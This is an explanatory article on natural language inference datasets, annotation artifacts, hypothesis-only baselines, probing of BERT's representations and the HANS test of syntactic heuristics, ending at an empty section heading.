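# Annotation artifacts and structural probes: how language models can encode syntax and still rely on heuristics

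## Inference datasets, sentence representations and probes

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The actor danced" does not follow from "The doctor near the actor danced", because the doctor danced, not the actor. A language model that only checks for word overlap (whether every word of the shorter sentence also occurs in the longer one) will wrongly answer that it does. The same check gives the right answer for many other pairs. "Tourists helped the lawyer", for instance, does follow from "Angry tourists helped the lawyer". Both pairs come from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which introduced HANS, a test set designed to catch models that rely on such rules.

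Researchers in the late 2010s found that shortcuts of this kind accounted for part of many language models' inference scores. Yet fairly simple tools could recover the grammatical structure needed to resolve the doctor and actor example from the same models' internal vectors. Both findings can be true because a model may not use all the information in its vectors.

### The task and its two main datasets

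A model receives two sentences, a premise to treat as true and a hypothesis to classify. The correct label is *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, *contradiction* if it must be false, and *neutral* if it could be either.

The labels follow everyday judgment rather than formal logic, as the instructions for the first large dataset show. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced that dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a photo's caption but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the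 instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

The workers never saw the photo, but it meant that both sentences in a pair could be read as describing the same scene. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same sinking, and earlier datasets had not specified whether to assume this. To check the labels, Bowman and colleagues showed about a tenth of the pairs to four more workers each and took the majority of the five votes. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs, and about 2% had no majority.

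Captions describe concrete, visible scenes, so SNLI contains few examples involving time, belief or possibility. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used the same method with more varied sources. Their corpus, MultiNLI, takes its premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction. It has 433,000 pairs, written by 387 workers. The training data covers only five of the genres. The "matched" test set uses those five, and the "mismatched" set uses the other five to test how well a model handles unfamiliar kinds of text.

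The mismatched set is a weaker check than its name suggests. The best model that Williams and colleagues trained on MultiNLI scored 72.3% on the matched genres and 72.1% on the mismatched ones. The premises differ between the two sets, but workers wrote the hypotheses for both in the same way, by inventing a sentence to fit a given premise and label. A habit such as using negation to write contradictions would therefore appear in the training data and in both test sets. Such patterns, which predict the label without being a reason for it, are called annotation artifacts.

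### From words to vectors to a label

Most experiments on these datasets study BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) developed at Google and described in *BERT*. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveys more than 150 studies of the model.

BERT splits a text into words and pieces of words and looks up a starting vector, or list of numbers, for each piece. It then passes these vectors through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every piece by mixing in information from the other vectors in the text, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. The smaller of BERT's two main versions has twelve layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. Unlike older word vectors, which were the same in every sentence, BERT's are contextual. After a few layers, the vector for "danced" depends on the words around it and may carry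 information about who did the dancing. A model's representation of a word or sentence at a given layer is the vector it computes for that word or sentence there.

BERT is trained in two stages. In the first, pretraining, it learns from 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, without human labels. The training program picks 15% of the word pieces at random, hides most of them, and adjusts the model until it predicts the originals well. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, contrast this with left-to-right models, which predict each word only from the words before it. BERT uses the words on both sides of a hidden one. It also learns to tell whether two passages were next to each other in the source.

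This procedure makes no explicit use of grammar, but grammar may help with it. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post on work with the linguist Christopher Manning, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the words "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who has run out. A model that tracks the sentence's structure can better predict that the chef will next stock up and return to the restaurant, rather than find no food and go on to another store. This is a reason to look for syntax in the vectors, but not evidence that it is there.

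The second stage is fine-tuning, in which the pretrained model learns a particular task from labeled examples. For NLI, BERT receives the premise and hypothesis as one sequence, with a separator between them and a special classification token at the start that stands for no word. This token's vector in the last layer, which Devlin and colleagues call C, serves as the summary of the whole pair. A small classifier head multiplies C by a matrix with three rows, one per label, and turns the three scores into probabilities. The head adds only 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights to the roughly 110 million in the encoder, the part of the model that produces the vectors. Fine-tuning adjusts all these weights together, so it changes the representations as well as how the head uses them. The fine-tuned model reached 84.6% accuracy on the matched test set of MultiNLI.

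Many of the later experiments look for a property in only part of the vector space. A linear subspace is a flat region through the origin, such as a line or plane in three-dimensional space. A matrix B with k rows and 768 columns turns a vector h into a shorter vector Bh of k numbers, keeping only what lies in a subspace of at most k dimensions. For example, a map that keeps the first two of three coordinates sends (2, 5, 9) and (2, 5, −4) to the same point. The subspace need not line up with the coordinates. A model could store tense in a weighted sum of two hundred numbers, and someone who inspected the numbers one at a time would miss it.

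### Dependency trees and distance

The relevant structure in "The doctor near the actor danced" is easiest to see in a dependency tree, a diagram that links words to the words they depend on, called their heads. *Dependency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines it as a tree in which one word, the root, has no head, every other word has exactly one, and a single path leads from the root to each word. Here the root is "danced", "doctor" depends on it as its subject, and the phrase "near the actor" depends on "doctor".

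The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. It can differ a lot from their distance in the sentence, and it depends on the annotation scheme. The basic scheme in the *Stanford typed dependencies manual* (2008) by de Marneffe and Manning makes "near" depend on "doctor" and "actor" depend on "near". Universal Dependencies, a newer scheme that covers more than 100 languages, makes "actor" depend directly on "doctor" and "near" depend on "actor".

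| Word pair | Positions apart in the sentence | Links apart, Stanford | Links apart, Universal Dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor, danced | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| actor, danced | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| doctor, actor | 3 | 2 | 1 |

"Actor" is next to the verb but further from it in the tree than "doctor" is, under either scheme. If we know the tree distance between every pair of words in a sentence, we can redraw the tree, except for the direction of its links, by joining the words that are one link apart. Hewitt and Manning (2019) use this fact in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, where they search for a linear map under which distances between word vectors match distances in the tree.

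### Probes, and what they leave open

A probe is a small model that learns to predict some property from the representations of a larger one. In the setup described in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), an original model f, trained on its own task, computes a representation f_l(x) of an input x at layer l. A second dataset labels each input with a property z. The probe g learns to predict z from f_l(x) while f stays frozen, so training the probe does not change the representations.

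Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, describe a typical probing experiment. Researchers train a sentence encoder on MultiNLI, freeze it, and run a new set of sentences through it. They then train a classifier to predict from each sentence's vector whether the main verb is in the past or present tense. If the classifier does well on unseen sentences, they conclude that the encoder's vectors encode tense.

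A probe accuracy of 80% means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline always guesses the most common answer. A more demanding one trains the same probe on an encoder with random weights. Belinkov notes that even random features contain a good deal of decodable information. High accuracy may also reflect what the probe learned in training rather than what the representation encodes. John Hewitt and Percy Liang tested for this by training probes on random labels, which a probe can reproduce only by memorizing them. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity, while more flexible ones often had high accuracy but low selectivity.

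Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Those who want to estimate how much information the vectors hold about a property can argue for the most powerful probe available. Others care about extractability, meaning how easily a learner can pick up the property, so they count it against the representation if a probe has to be very complex or needs a lot of data. Extractability is more directly relevant to heuristics, because a classifier head is also a learner with limited capacity and training data.

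A property is *encoded* if a probe can predict it from the representation well above suitable baselines. The model *uses* the property if changing or removing it in the representation changes the model's output in the expected way. Probing alone cannot show whether a property is used because, as Belinkov points out, researchers train the model f and the probe g separately, and the original task plays no part in computing the probe's score.

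A probe can read all 768 dimensions of C, but at most two can affect BERT's label probabilities, because these depend only on the differences between three scores. A probe can also read the other word vectors in the last layer, which never reach the classifier head. Syntax in those vectors can influence the label only through earlier layers, by shaping C. It may well do so, but finding out requires intervening in the model.

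Whether the task needs the property is a separate question, and the answer may differ between the task and the dataset. NLI as a task clearly needs sentence structure, since without it the doctor and the actor would be interchangeable. But a dataset only approximates the task, as Ravichander and colleagues stress, and it may contain few pairs whose label depends on structure. One baseline that Williams and colleagues ran represents each sentence as the sum of its word vectors, so "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" have identical representations. It still scored 80.6% on SNLI and 64.8% on the matched half of MultiNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives 34.3% and 36.5%. A model can therefore label much of both datasets correctly without using word order.

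That inference works only because the baseline's design prevents it from using word order. The design of a model like BERT rules out very little, so its test accuracy cannot show whether the dataset requires syntax. Nor can it show whether the vectors encode syntax, because accuracy measures only whether the predicted labels are correct. It also cannot show whether the model uses syntax, because two rules that agree on every test example get the same score. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with a toy dataset of stars and moons, which a program can tell apart by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location in the image. The network in the example had learned to use location, but an ordinary test set, drawn from the same source as the training images, cannot distinguish that rule from the other two.

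McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the initial weights of the classifier head and the order of the training examples. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI's held-out matched development set. They then tested the models on pairs where the first sentence does not entail the second because the subject and object are swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with chance at 50%. All 100 runs had started from the same pretrained encoder, so any syntactic information that pretraining had encoded in its vectors was available to every run.

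## Predicting the label from the hypothesis alone

The word-summing baseline that scored 80.6% on SNLI ignored word order but used both sentences. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. FastText treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences, so it can use little grammatical information.

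Without a premise, the task makes no sense. Nobody can know whether "A boy is crying" follows from a sentence they have not read, and a classifier should do no better than always choosing the most common label. It did much better:

| Dataset | Most common label | fastText, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched genres | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

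Moving to unfamiliar genres cost the classifier only 1.6 points, as one would expect if it relies on workers' writing habits.

### Words and lengths that give the label away

To find the cues, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label in the training data:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class)) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were independent. PMI is zero for a word that is unrelated to the label and positive for one that occurs with it more often than expected by chance. An equivalent form, log [ p(class | word) / p(class) ], is easier to calculate by hand.

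This measure can overrate rare words. A word that occurs five times, by chance always in contradictions, gets the highest possible score. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count. The table below shows the effect on two real words and an invented rare one. The real counts come from a subset of 133,629 SNLI pairs that Proebsting and Poliak (2024) analyzed in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*. The calculation uses natural logarithms and assumes that a third of all hypotheses are contradictions.

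| Word | Hypotheses containing it | Share that are contradictions | PMI | PMI with 100 added to each count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | 1,747 | 84% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| naked | 248 | 88% | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| (invented) | 5 | 100% | 1.10 | 0.03 |

For "sleeping", the raw score is log(0.84 / 0.333) = 0.92. Adding 100 to the count for each label changes about 1,467 contradictions out of 1,747 to 1,567 out of 2,047, or 76.6%. This lowers the score to 0.83. The ranking of the three words reverses, and the common word now ranks first.

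The words that mark entailment are mostly generic. Workers wrote "animal" for a dog, "instrument" for a guitar and "outdoors" for a beach, and they replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least". Neutral hypotheses add a plausible detail that the premise does not specify: an adjective such as "tall" or "sad", a superlative such as "favorite", or a reason that starts with "because".

Contradictions often contain "nobody", "no" or "never", or name something incompatible with most premises. "Sleeping" rules out nearly every activity in a photo, and "naked" rules out any description of clothes. "Cat" also signals contradiction because many of the photos show dogs. In one example from Gururangan and colleagues' poster, a worker contradicted "Three dogs racing on racetrack" with "Three cats race on a track".

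Some of these cues almost determine the label. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, found that 99.7% of SNLI training hypotheses with the word "Nobody" were contradictions. But no single word covers much of the data. Of the five words with the highest PMI for contradiction in SNLI, none appears in more than 3.2% of contradictions, so the classifier's 67% accuracy must come from many cues that each cover a small share of the examples.

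Length is another cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. This pattern fits with annotators adding details to write neutral hypotheses and dropping them to write entailed ones.

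The workers' instructions may have prompted some of these habits. Bowman and colleagues' example of an entailment, "There are animals outdoors", contains two of the marker words and omits the number of dogs. Their neutral example adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". Their contradiction puts the pets on a couch, and in Proebsting and Poliak's subset 81% of the hypotheses with "couch" are contradictions. Workers might have chosen these words anyway, though, and the examples don't explain the use of negation, since none of them contains it. Workers may have negated sentences simply because that is the quickest way to make them false.

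Other tasks provide better evidence that examples shape what workers write. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared instructions with collected data for 14 benchmarks, most for question answering and none for NLI. In the reading comprehension dataset Quoref, about 36% of the examples in the instructions asked for a name in nearly the same words, as did about 59% of the questions workers wrote. For Quoref and one other benchmark, Parmar and colleagues also looked at questions from workers who had seen no examples, and found that the dominant patterns were much rarer.

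### Other datasets and other authors

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. They used InferSent, a neural network that processes words in order. It reached 69.0% on SNLI and did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. On the other four, it learned to give the most common label every time. Workers had not written hypotheses to fit a label in any of those four, but they had not done so in four of the six datasets with usable cues either. How a dataset was constructed is therefore not a reliable guide to whether it contains such cues.

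A model can score well without the premise even when the dataset has no artifact to exploit. On the dataset Poliak and colleagues call SPR, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, above the best published result for models that used both sentences. Many SPR hypotheses state whether something was sentient or aware. The model correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected the same statement about a campaign, as a person could from general knowledge. In another dataset, FN+, a program made the hypotheses by swapping words in the premise, and the false ones were often ungrammatical. Of the hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues sampled from the model's correct answers, 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, against 20% of the others. A grammatical error doesn't make a sentence false, so this cue is an artifact in the strict sense.

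Replacing the workers with language models does not remove the problem. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the original SNLI instructions and had them write new hypotheses for a third of the premises. They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone:

| Author of the hypotheses | BERT's accuracy without the premise | Labels that Proebsting and Poliak agreed with |
|---|---|---|
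| SNLI workers | 72% | 92.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 83.7% |
| Llama 2 | 91% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 94.3% |

GPT-4's data had the most accurate labels of the four but also the strongest artifacts, so checking labels one by one does not prevent artifacts. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. Each of these sentences may correctly contradict its premise, but repeating the phrase so often makes it a near-certain sign of contradiction.

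The models' hypotheses share many patterns with the workers'. A BERT classifier trained on the workers' hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on SNLI. Some words from the instructions were also cues to the label, such as "catch" in Llama's neutral hypotheses and "couch" in Mistral's contradictions. These were 2023 models given a single fixed prompt, and their output was not filtered, so the figures don't show how well newer models could do with precautions.

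### Easy and Hard examples

A hypothesis-only classifier shows that a shortcut is available. To see how much it mattered for models that receive both sentences, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set in two. Examples that fastText had labeled correctly without the premise were Easy, and the rest were Hard. They then trained three of the best inference models of the time on the ordinary training data and scored them on each part:

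| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MultiNLI matched, Easy | MultiNLI matched, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

DIIN misclassified 6.6% of the Easy SNLI examples and 27.3% of the Hard ones, about four times the rate. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts in the hypothesis.

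A model that copied fastText's answers would, by construction, score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. DIIN scores 72.7% on Hard, so it must get a good deal of its information from the premise.

Artifacts also may not explain the whole gap, since Hard examples may be difficult for other reasons. For instance, mislabeled examples would tend to end up in the Hard set, because a classifier that has learned the usual pattern will disagree with their labels. One hard case that Liu and colleagues give may be mislabeled in this way. The premise describes a bare-chested man, the hypothesis describes a gentleman "with no chest hair", and the official label is entailment. But "bare-chested" means shirtless, so a model that answers "neutral" has arguably understood the pair better than the annotators did.

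Pretrained models narrowed the gap but did not close it. On Gururangan and colleagues' Hard SNLI examples, Liu and colleagues measured 80.3% for BERT and 82.7% for RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining. They also built a stricter split using phrases that occur with one label at least 80% of the time in the training data. In their hard set, every such phrase in the hypothesis is associated with a wrong label. BERT scored 71.2% on this hard set and 98.2% on the matching easy set.

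Gururangan and colleagues explain why deleting the Easy examples and training on the rest can replace old artifacts with new ones. Suppose that "no" occurs in 1,000 hypotheses, of which 840 are contradictions, 80 neutral and 80 entailments. If we delete the 840 as too easy, none of the remaining hypotheses containing "no" is a contradiction, and a model can learn that the word rules contradiction out, the opposite of the original artifact.

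Deleting pairs also removes useful training examples. A model needs some pairs that depend on facts such as a dog being an animal. An artifact lies in how words are distributed across labels, not in any single pair, so Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues across labels instead of trying to eliminate them.

### Cues that need both sentences

If a high hypothesis-only score reveals artifacts, it is tempting to take a low one as a clean bill of health. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed a counterexample. (A partial-input baseline is any model trained on only part of each input, such as the hypothesis.) They added one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis, so that the two together determine the label:

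| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **Premise has E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so one code word alone tells a model nothing about the label. A model that sees both code words can get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

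Feng and colleagues then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. They gave a hypothesis-only BERT classifier one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so the extra word resolved 15% of the examples the classifier had got wrong. In one of them, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". Captions that mention a camera often describe people smiling at it, and workers contradicted those captions by writing about crying children. Some of the 4.5-point gain may not come from artifacts, because a noun from the premise can also be real evidence. In another of their examples, the noun is "train", from "toy train", and the hypothesis says that a boy is playing with toys.

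Researchers still check newer datasets this way. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two 27-billion-parameter models scored between 21% and 29% without the premise, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. It concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. But a baseline can detect a cue only if it has learned from examples that contain it. The scores are also F1 scores, which penalize a model for neglecting some of the labels, so a model that mostly answers "neutral", for example, when the premise is missing would also be expected to score below chance.

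### Whether full models ignore the premise

Even if a hypothesis-only classifier learns to use certain cues, that does not prove that a model given both sentences relies on them. Researchers can test the latter directly by changing the premise while keeping the hypothesis and its cues the same.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) did this by hand in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They picked 300 SNLI test examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly, and rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. This contradicts the original premise, in which she walks an ox in a green field, but follows from the new one, in which the ox carries her through the Sahara.

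A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI data gave the new correct label in 73% of cases on average, against 16% for the word-counting model. It could not have done this from the hypothesis alone, because the hypothesis had not changed. Still, 73% is well below its 91% on the ordinary test set, and RoBERTa was right only 42% of the time when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment. Neutral hypotheses are the ones with added motives and details, so these old cues may have outweighed the new premise. Each type of edit had 50 examples, so the 42% figure is imprecise.

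Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea. They took pairs that a model had labeled as entailment or contradiction, swapped in a premise from a random other pair, and counted how often the model changed its answer. With an unrelated premise the right answer is nearly always "neutral", so a model that uses the premise should change its answer nearly every time. On RTE, a small inference dataset with weak hypothesis cues, models did so in 97% to 100% of cases. On MultiNLI they did so much less often:

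| Model family | MultiNLI accuracy, smaller and larger version | Answers changed, smaller and larger version |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.5%, 86.3% | 74.6%, 64.3% |
| RoBERTa | 86.8%, 90.1% | 73.4%, 69.8% |
| DeBERTa | 90.0%, 91.3% | 78.8%, 68.6% |
| T5 | 85.8%, 89.3% | 81.3%, 71.5% |
| Flan-T5 | 86.1%, 90.4% | 81.8%, 77.1% |
| T5 v1.1 | 60.9%, 90.5% | 46.9%, 79.4% |

In five of the six families, the larger version was more accurate but changed its answer less often. The exception is T5 v1.1, whose smaller version had barely learned the task.

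These results are consistent with Srikanth and Rudinger's. Both teams found models that use the premise in most cases but fail to in a sizable minority. The teams used different datasets, and Elazar and colleagues had to leave out SNLI because its captions are so alike that a random premise often seems to describe the same person as the hypothesis. In a sample of 50 such pairs, "neutral" was correct only 70% of the time.

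The strength of a cue did not predict how much models relied on it. Partial-input baselines did very well on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset, yet models trained on the full input changed their answers about 98% of the time.

Some of the failures on MultiNLI may come from unfamiliar input rather than reliance on cues. Workers wrote each hypothesis for a particular premise, so the dataset has no pairs of unrelated sentences. When Elazar and colleagues added such pairs to the training data of the larger T5, the share of changed answers rose from 71.5% to 99.7%. The model's accuracy on the standard test stayed at 89.3%, so that test could not have detected the difference.

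The swap test can also mislead, as Elazar and colleagues point out. A random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so a model that only checked for word overlap would change its answer almost every time and appear to use the premise properly. Overlap is a real cue in SNLI, where Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, against 0.2% of the others. A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect this cue because it depends on both sentences. Exposing a model that relies on it requires pairs with high overlap and no entailment, like the doctor and actor example in HANS.

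## The HANS test of three syntactic heuristics

In every pair in HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. A model that only checks for overlap will always answer "entailment", which is wrong for half of the pairs. McCoy and colleagues designed the set around three heuristics of this kind.

Under the *lexical overlap heuristic*, a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words, in any order. Under the *subsequence heuristic*, it entails any unbroken run of its words. Under the *constituent heuristic*, it entails any complete subtree of its parse tree, meaning a phrase or clause that forms a grammatical unit.

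| Heuristic | A pair where it succeeds | A pair where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" / "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | "The artist and the student called the judge" / "The student called the judge" | "The judges heard the actors resigned" / "The judges heard the actors" |
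| Constituent | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" / "The judges shouted" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" |

The three heuristics are nested. A constituent is always an unbroken run of words from the premise, so wherever the constituent heuristic applies, the subsequence and lexical overlap heuristics do too. Those two also apply in cases where the constituent heuristic does not. For example, the subsequence heuristic predicts that "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced", because the words "the actor danced" are adjacent in the premise. They do not form a constituent, because "the actor" belongs to the phrase "near the actor".

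### How the training data favor the heuristics

McCoy and colleagues expected models to pick up these rules because MultiNLI rewards them. They counted the training pairs to which each heuristic applies:

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share that support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

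Each row includes the rows below it, so subtracting the last row from the one above leaves 14 contradicting pairs like the doctor and actor example, where the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise but not a constituent. MultiNLI has 392,702 training pairs, so a model that gets all 261 contradicting pairs wrong loses less than 0.1 percentage points of training accuracy.

Even those exceptions may do little to help a model learn syntax. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these with a shallow rule that a missing negation means contradiction, and keep the overlap heuristic for everything else. Few of the remaining 128 are as clear as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency", which does not entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

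The imbalance probably comes from how workers wrote the hypotheses. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) suggests that reusing the premise's words was the easiest way to write a sentence that follows from it. Because MultiNLI covers several genres, McCoy and colleagues conjecture that any crowdsourced inference dataset would have the same bias, but they did not count the pairs in other datasets.

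### Thirty templates

McCoy and colleagues generated their test pairs from templates. For example, the premise template "The N1 P the N2 V" (N for noun, P for preposition, V for verb) goes with the hypothesis template "The N2 V", which produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each heuristic gives the right label on five of its templates and the wrong label on the other five. HANS has 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates, or 30,000 in total. The overlap pairs exclude subsequence cases, and the subsequence pairs exclude constituent cases, so a model's scores on the three groups are separate measurements.

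Two controls limit other influences on a model's answers. First, a model could reject "The book read the student" without comparing it with any premise, because books do not read. The vocabulary therefore contains only nouns that are plausible subjects or objects of the verbs they appear with. Second, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could hardly learn this from training data in which "believed" appears only with a noun as its object. McCoy and colleagues therefore used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data in each construction a template requires.

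HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so chance accuracy is 50%. It doesn't separate neutral from contradiction because the line between them was often unclear in these pairs. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, but most readers would assume not. For a model trained on the usual three labels, either "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment.

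### What models and people scored

The test covered four models trained on MultiNLI: the Decomposable Attention model (DAM), ESIM, SPINN and BERT. DAM ignores word order, and ESIM reads words in sequence. SPINN receives a parse tree with each sentence and combines words phrase by phrase. DAM and ESIM were among the models that Gururangan and colleagues had scored on Easy and Hard examples.

On pairs where the heuristics give the right answer, every model scored at least 93% in each group. The other half of HANS looked very different:

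| Model | MultiNLI test set | Non-entailed overlap pairs | Non-entailed subsequence pairs | Non-entailed constituent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

The models scored too far below chance to have been guessing. They answered "entailment" for almost every pair, as they would if they had adopted the heuristics.

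BERT's 16% on overlap pairs is an average over five different constructions. It scored 39% on conjunctions, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with "The actor saw the doctor", and 0% on swaps of subject and object. The 39% overstates BERT's ability to handle conjunctions, because it also wrongly rejected 23% of the entailed conjunction pairs. On passives, it predicted entailment whichever way round the roles were, so it scored 0% where the answer was non-entailment and 100% where it was entailment. On subsequence pairs built like the doctor and actor example, it scored 6%.

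The conditional sentence "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" entails neither that the doctor resigned nor that the lawyer danced. In such sentences, BERT correctly labeled the clause after words like "if" as not entailed about half the time, but it never did so for the main clause.

People found HANS harder than MultiNLI but did not fail in the same way as the models. The 95 Mechanical Turk workers whose answers McCoy and colleagues kept averaged 76%, compared with 92% for workers on MultiNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists who did not know the project averaged 97%. The workers' figure depends on a strict filter, since the researchers discarded another 105 participants for missing at least one of ten easy control questions. Some HANS sentences are known to mislead readers. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some participants in an older experiment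 said that Jerry had played the violin.

The workers' accuracy on each type of pair is more informative than their average accuracy. They scored 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on the rest, whereas someone who followed the heuristics would have scored near 100% on entailed pairs and near 0% on the rest.

### Whether BERT had the information it needed

BERT might fail when the subject and object are swapped because its vectors do not distinguish the two. Or the vectors might distinguish them, but training on MultiNLI does not teach the model to use the distinction. McCoy and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to a shortage of evidence in the training data.

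*Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019) hid the verb in sentences from Wikipedia and compared the scores that BERT gave to its singular and plural forms, such as "has" and "have". To choose the right form, a model has to work out which noun is the subject. In the difficult sentences, one to four nouns stood between the subject and the verb, all of them plural if the subject was singular, or singular if it was plural. BERT preferred the correct form in 96% to 97% of these sentences. Goldberg also used sentences from a source that had replaced the content words with random ones, so that the meaning could not help. BERT preferred the correct form in 83% of those.

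Goldberg found that BERT succeeds at agreement before any fine-tuning. McCoy and colleagues inferred that the fine-tuned model, which scored 0% on swaps, still had this syntactic information. They did not test this, but thought it unlikely that training on a much smaller corpus had removed the information. A later study by Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, supports their inference. It found that fine-tuning on MultiNLI lowered a probe's score for dependency relations by only about half a point.

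Passing an agreement test also doesn't show that a model knows enough to handle every construction in HANS. It shows that the model can find a verb's grammatical subject, which is enough for swaps, where the two sentences have different subjects. But "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers" have the same subject, so a model that only compared subjects would wrongly answer "entailment". To get passives right, it must also know that the subject of a passive verb is the one acted on.

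SPINN was trained on the same data as DAM and ESIM but did better on the subsequence and constituent pairs, so MultiNLI must contain some evidence against the heuristics. Whether a model learns from that evidence depends partly on its design. The cause of BERT's better scores on overlap pairs is harder to identify, because BERT differs from the other three models both in its design and in its pretraining on an enormous amount of text.

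### Retraining with some constructions withheld

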